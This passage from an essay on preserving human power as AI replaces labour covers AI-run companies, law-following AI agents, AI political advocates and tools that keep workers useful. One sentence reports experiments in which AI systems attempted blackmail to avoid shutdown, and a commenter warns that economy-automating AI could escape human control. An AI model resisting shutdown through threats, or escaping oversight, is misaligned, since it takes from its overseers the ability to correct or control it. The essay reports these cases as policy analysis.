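Arbel and colleagues want people to remain responsible for AI systems even when people no longer do the work. They propose a new kind of company that AI systems run and identifiable people own. Every contract or payment would need a digital certificate unique to the company, so a court could trace harmful actions to the owners and make the company pay damages from its own assets. They think too few companies would adopt this voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. The proposal would help people who sue, but it would also put AI systems in the executive jobs that Drago and Laine want to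 reserve for humans.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe and a different group of colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. This could replace some of the leverage that soldiers and police have when they refuse orders. In the earlier example, armed drones let a ruler control his capital with 800 loyal officers instead of 10,000. If the drones refused to fire on peaceful protesters because doing so was illegal, he would need the other officers again.

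AI systems that follow the law would need no human labor, and they would directly make repression harder. Their weakness is that someone has to decide what the law requires. South Africa's apartheid government used statutes to control where Black people could live and travel, and a system that followed the law would have enforced them. A human officer can refuse an order that is legal but wrong. A ruler who controlled parliament and the courts could also make most of his orders legal before giving them. Still, passing a law takes time and usually happens in public, so citizens would have some warning.

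Whoever trains an AI system can also remove its limits. Under Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic can rewrite the document, and the company says some specialized models fall outside it. Customers can also switch to another company's system. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

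A legal requirement would be harder to avoid than one company's policy, at least if outside inspectors could test the systems that police and soldiers use. Developers would also have to make the limits on these systems reliable. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown.

### AI advocates for citizens

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that learns their political views and votes on each bill for them, though the citizen could step in at any time. Drago and Laine would use similar agents to tell policymakers what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also favor AI delegates, partly because people may otherwise be too slow to compete with the AI systems that replace them.

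An AI advocate could keep working when its owner had no job, but its effect would depend on its powers. An advocate that could file appeals would have more force than one that only reported its owner's opinions, which would amount to an elaborate poll. Large numbers of appeals would have had such force against Robodebt, for example.

Advocates from the same company could also share a bias. Suppose 52 percent of citizens support a bill. If every advocate has a 10 percent chance of misreading its owner, the mistakes mostly cancel out and the bill still passes with 51.6 percent. But if a company's update makes 5 percent of the supporters' advocates vote no, support falls to 49.4 percent and the bill fails, even though every citizen still has the right to vote.

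Lavi acknowledges this danger and worries more about how her plan would begin. Leaders would have to set up the system and then give up much of their power to it, and people who work hard to gain power usually want to keep it. She calls the idea almost paradoxical but defends it as a gamble, since a system that nobody develops will never be used. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would necessarily serve people better, because a state that follows public opinion more closely is also easier to steer by manipulating that opinion.

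Governments have tried only weaker versions. Taiwan's government has used Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements, to consult citizens on questions such as how to regulate Uber. Officials then decided what to do with the results.

### Keeping people useful for longer

Drago and Laine do not think laws and funds will be enough, and write that institutional solutions alone "won't be stable". In an earlier part of *The Intelligence Curse*, they warn readers to worry about any arrangement that leaves them without power, even a comfortable one.

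One proposal is to extend the period in which companies and states need people. Developers would build tools that help workers do more, and would put less effort into agents that replace them. Cheap models that run on local computers would let small businesses use AI without depending on a large AI lab. Later, each person might have an agent trained on their own knowledge and judgment, and the state would tax the person on what the agent earned.

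Spreading powerful AI widely would also give it to criminals and terrorists. Drago and Laine want governments to fund defenses against engineered diseases and cyberattacks on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American program that accelerated Covid vaccines. They fear that after a disaster governments would take control of AI themselves, concentrating the power they want to spread. A commenter on the online version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape human control, which would make the loss of jobs a minor problem.

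It is also hard to keep a helpful tool from replacing its users, or to keep it available. Drago and Laine pointed to Cursor, a coding tool that left a human programmer in charge. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in "Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX" that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI models. Programmers who used Cursor to stay competitive had no say in the dispute.

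Drago and Laine admit that helpful tools will not protect workers forever, but they hoped for at least a few years of protection. They based this partly on measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete, in terms of how long a skilled person would take. On the trend they used, that length doubled about every seven months, and it would be almost seven years before AI could handle month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability. The UK AI Security Institute's "How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?" (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months. At that pace, the same progress would take a little over four years, until about the middle of 2029. Clearly defined software tasks are easier for AI than most jobs, so many people would probably keep their leverage for longer. But Americans who want to win a binding promise before mid-2029 have one presidential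 election left, in 2028.
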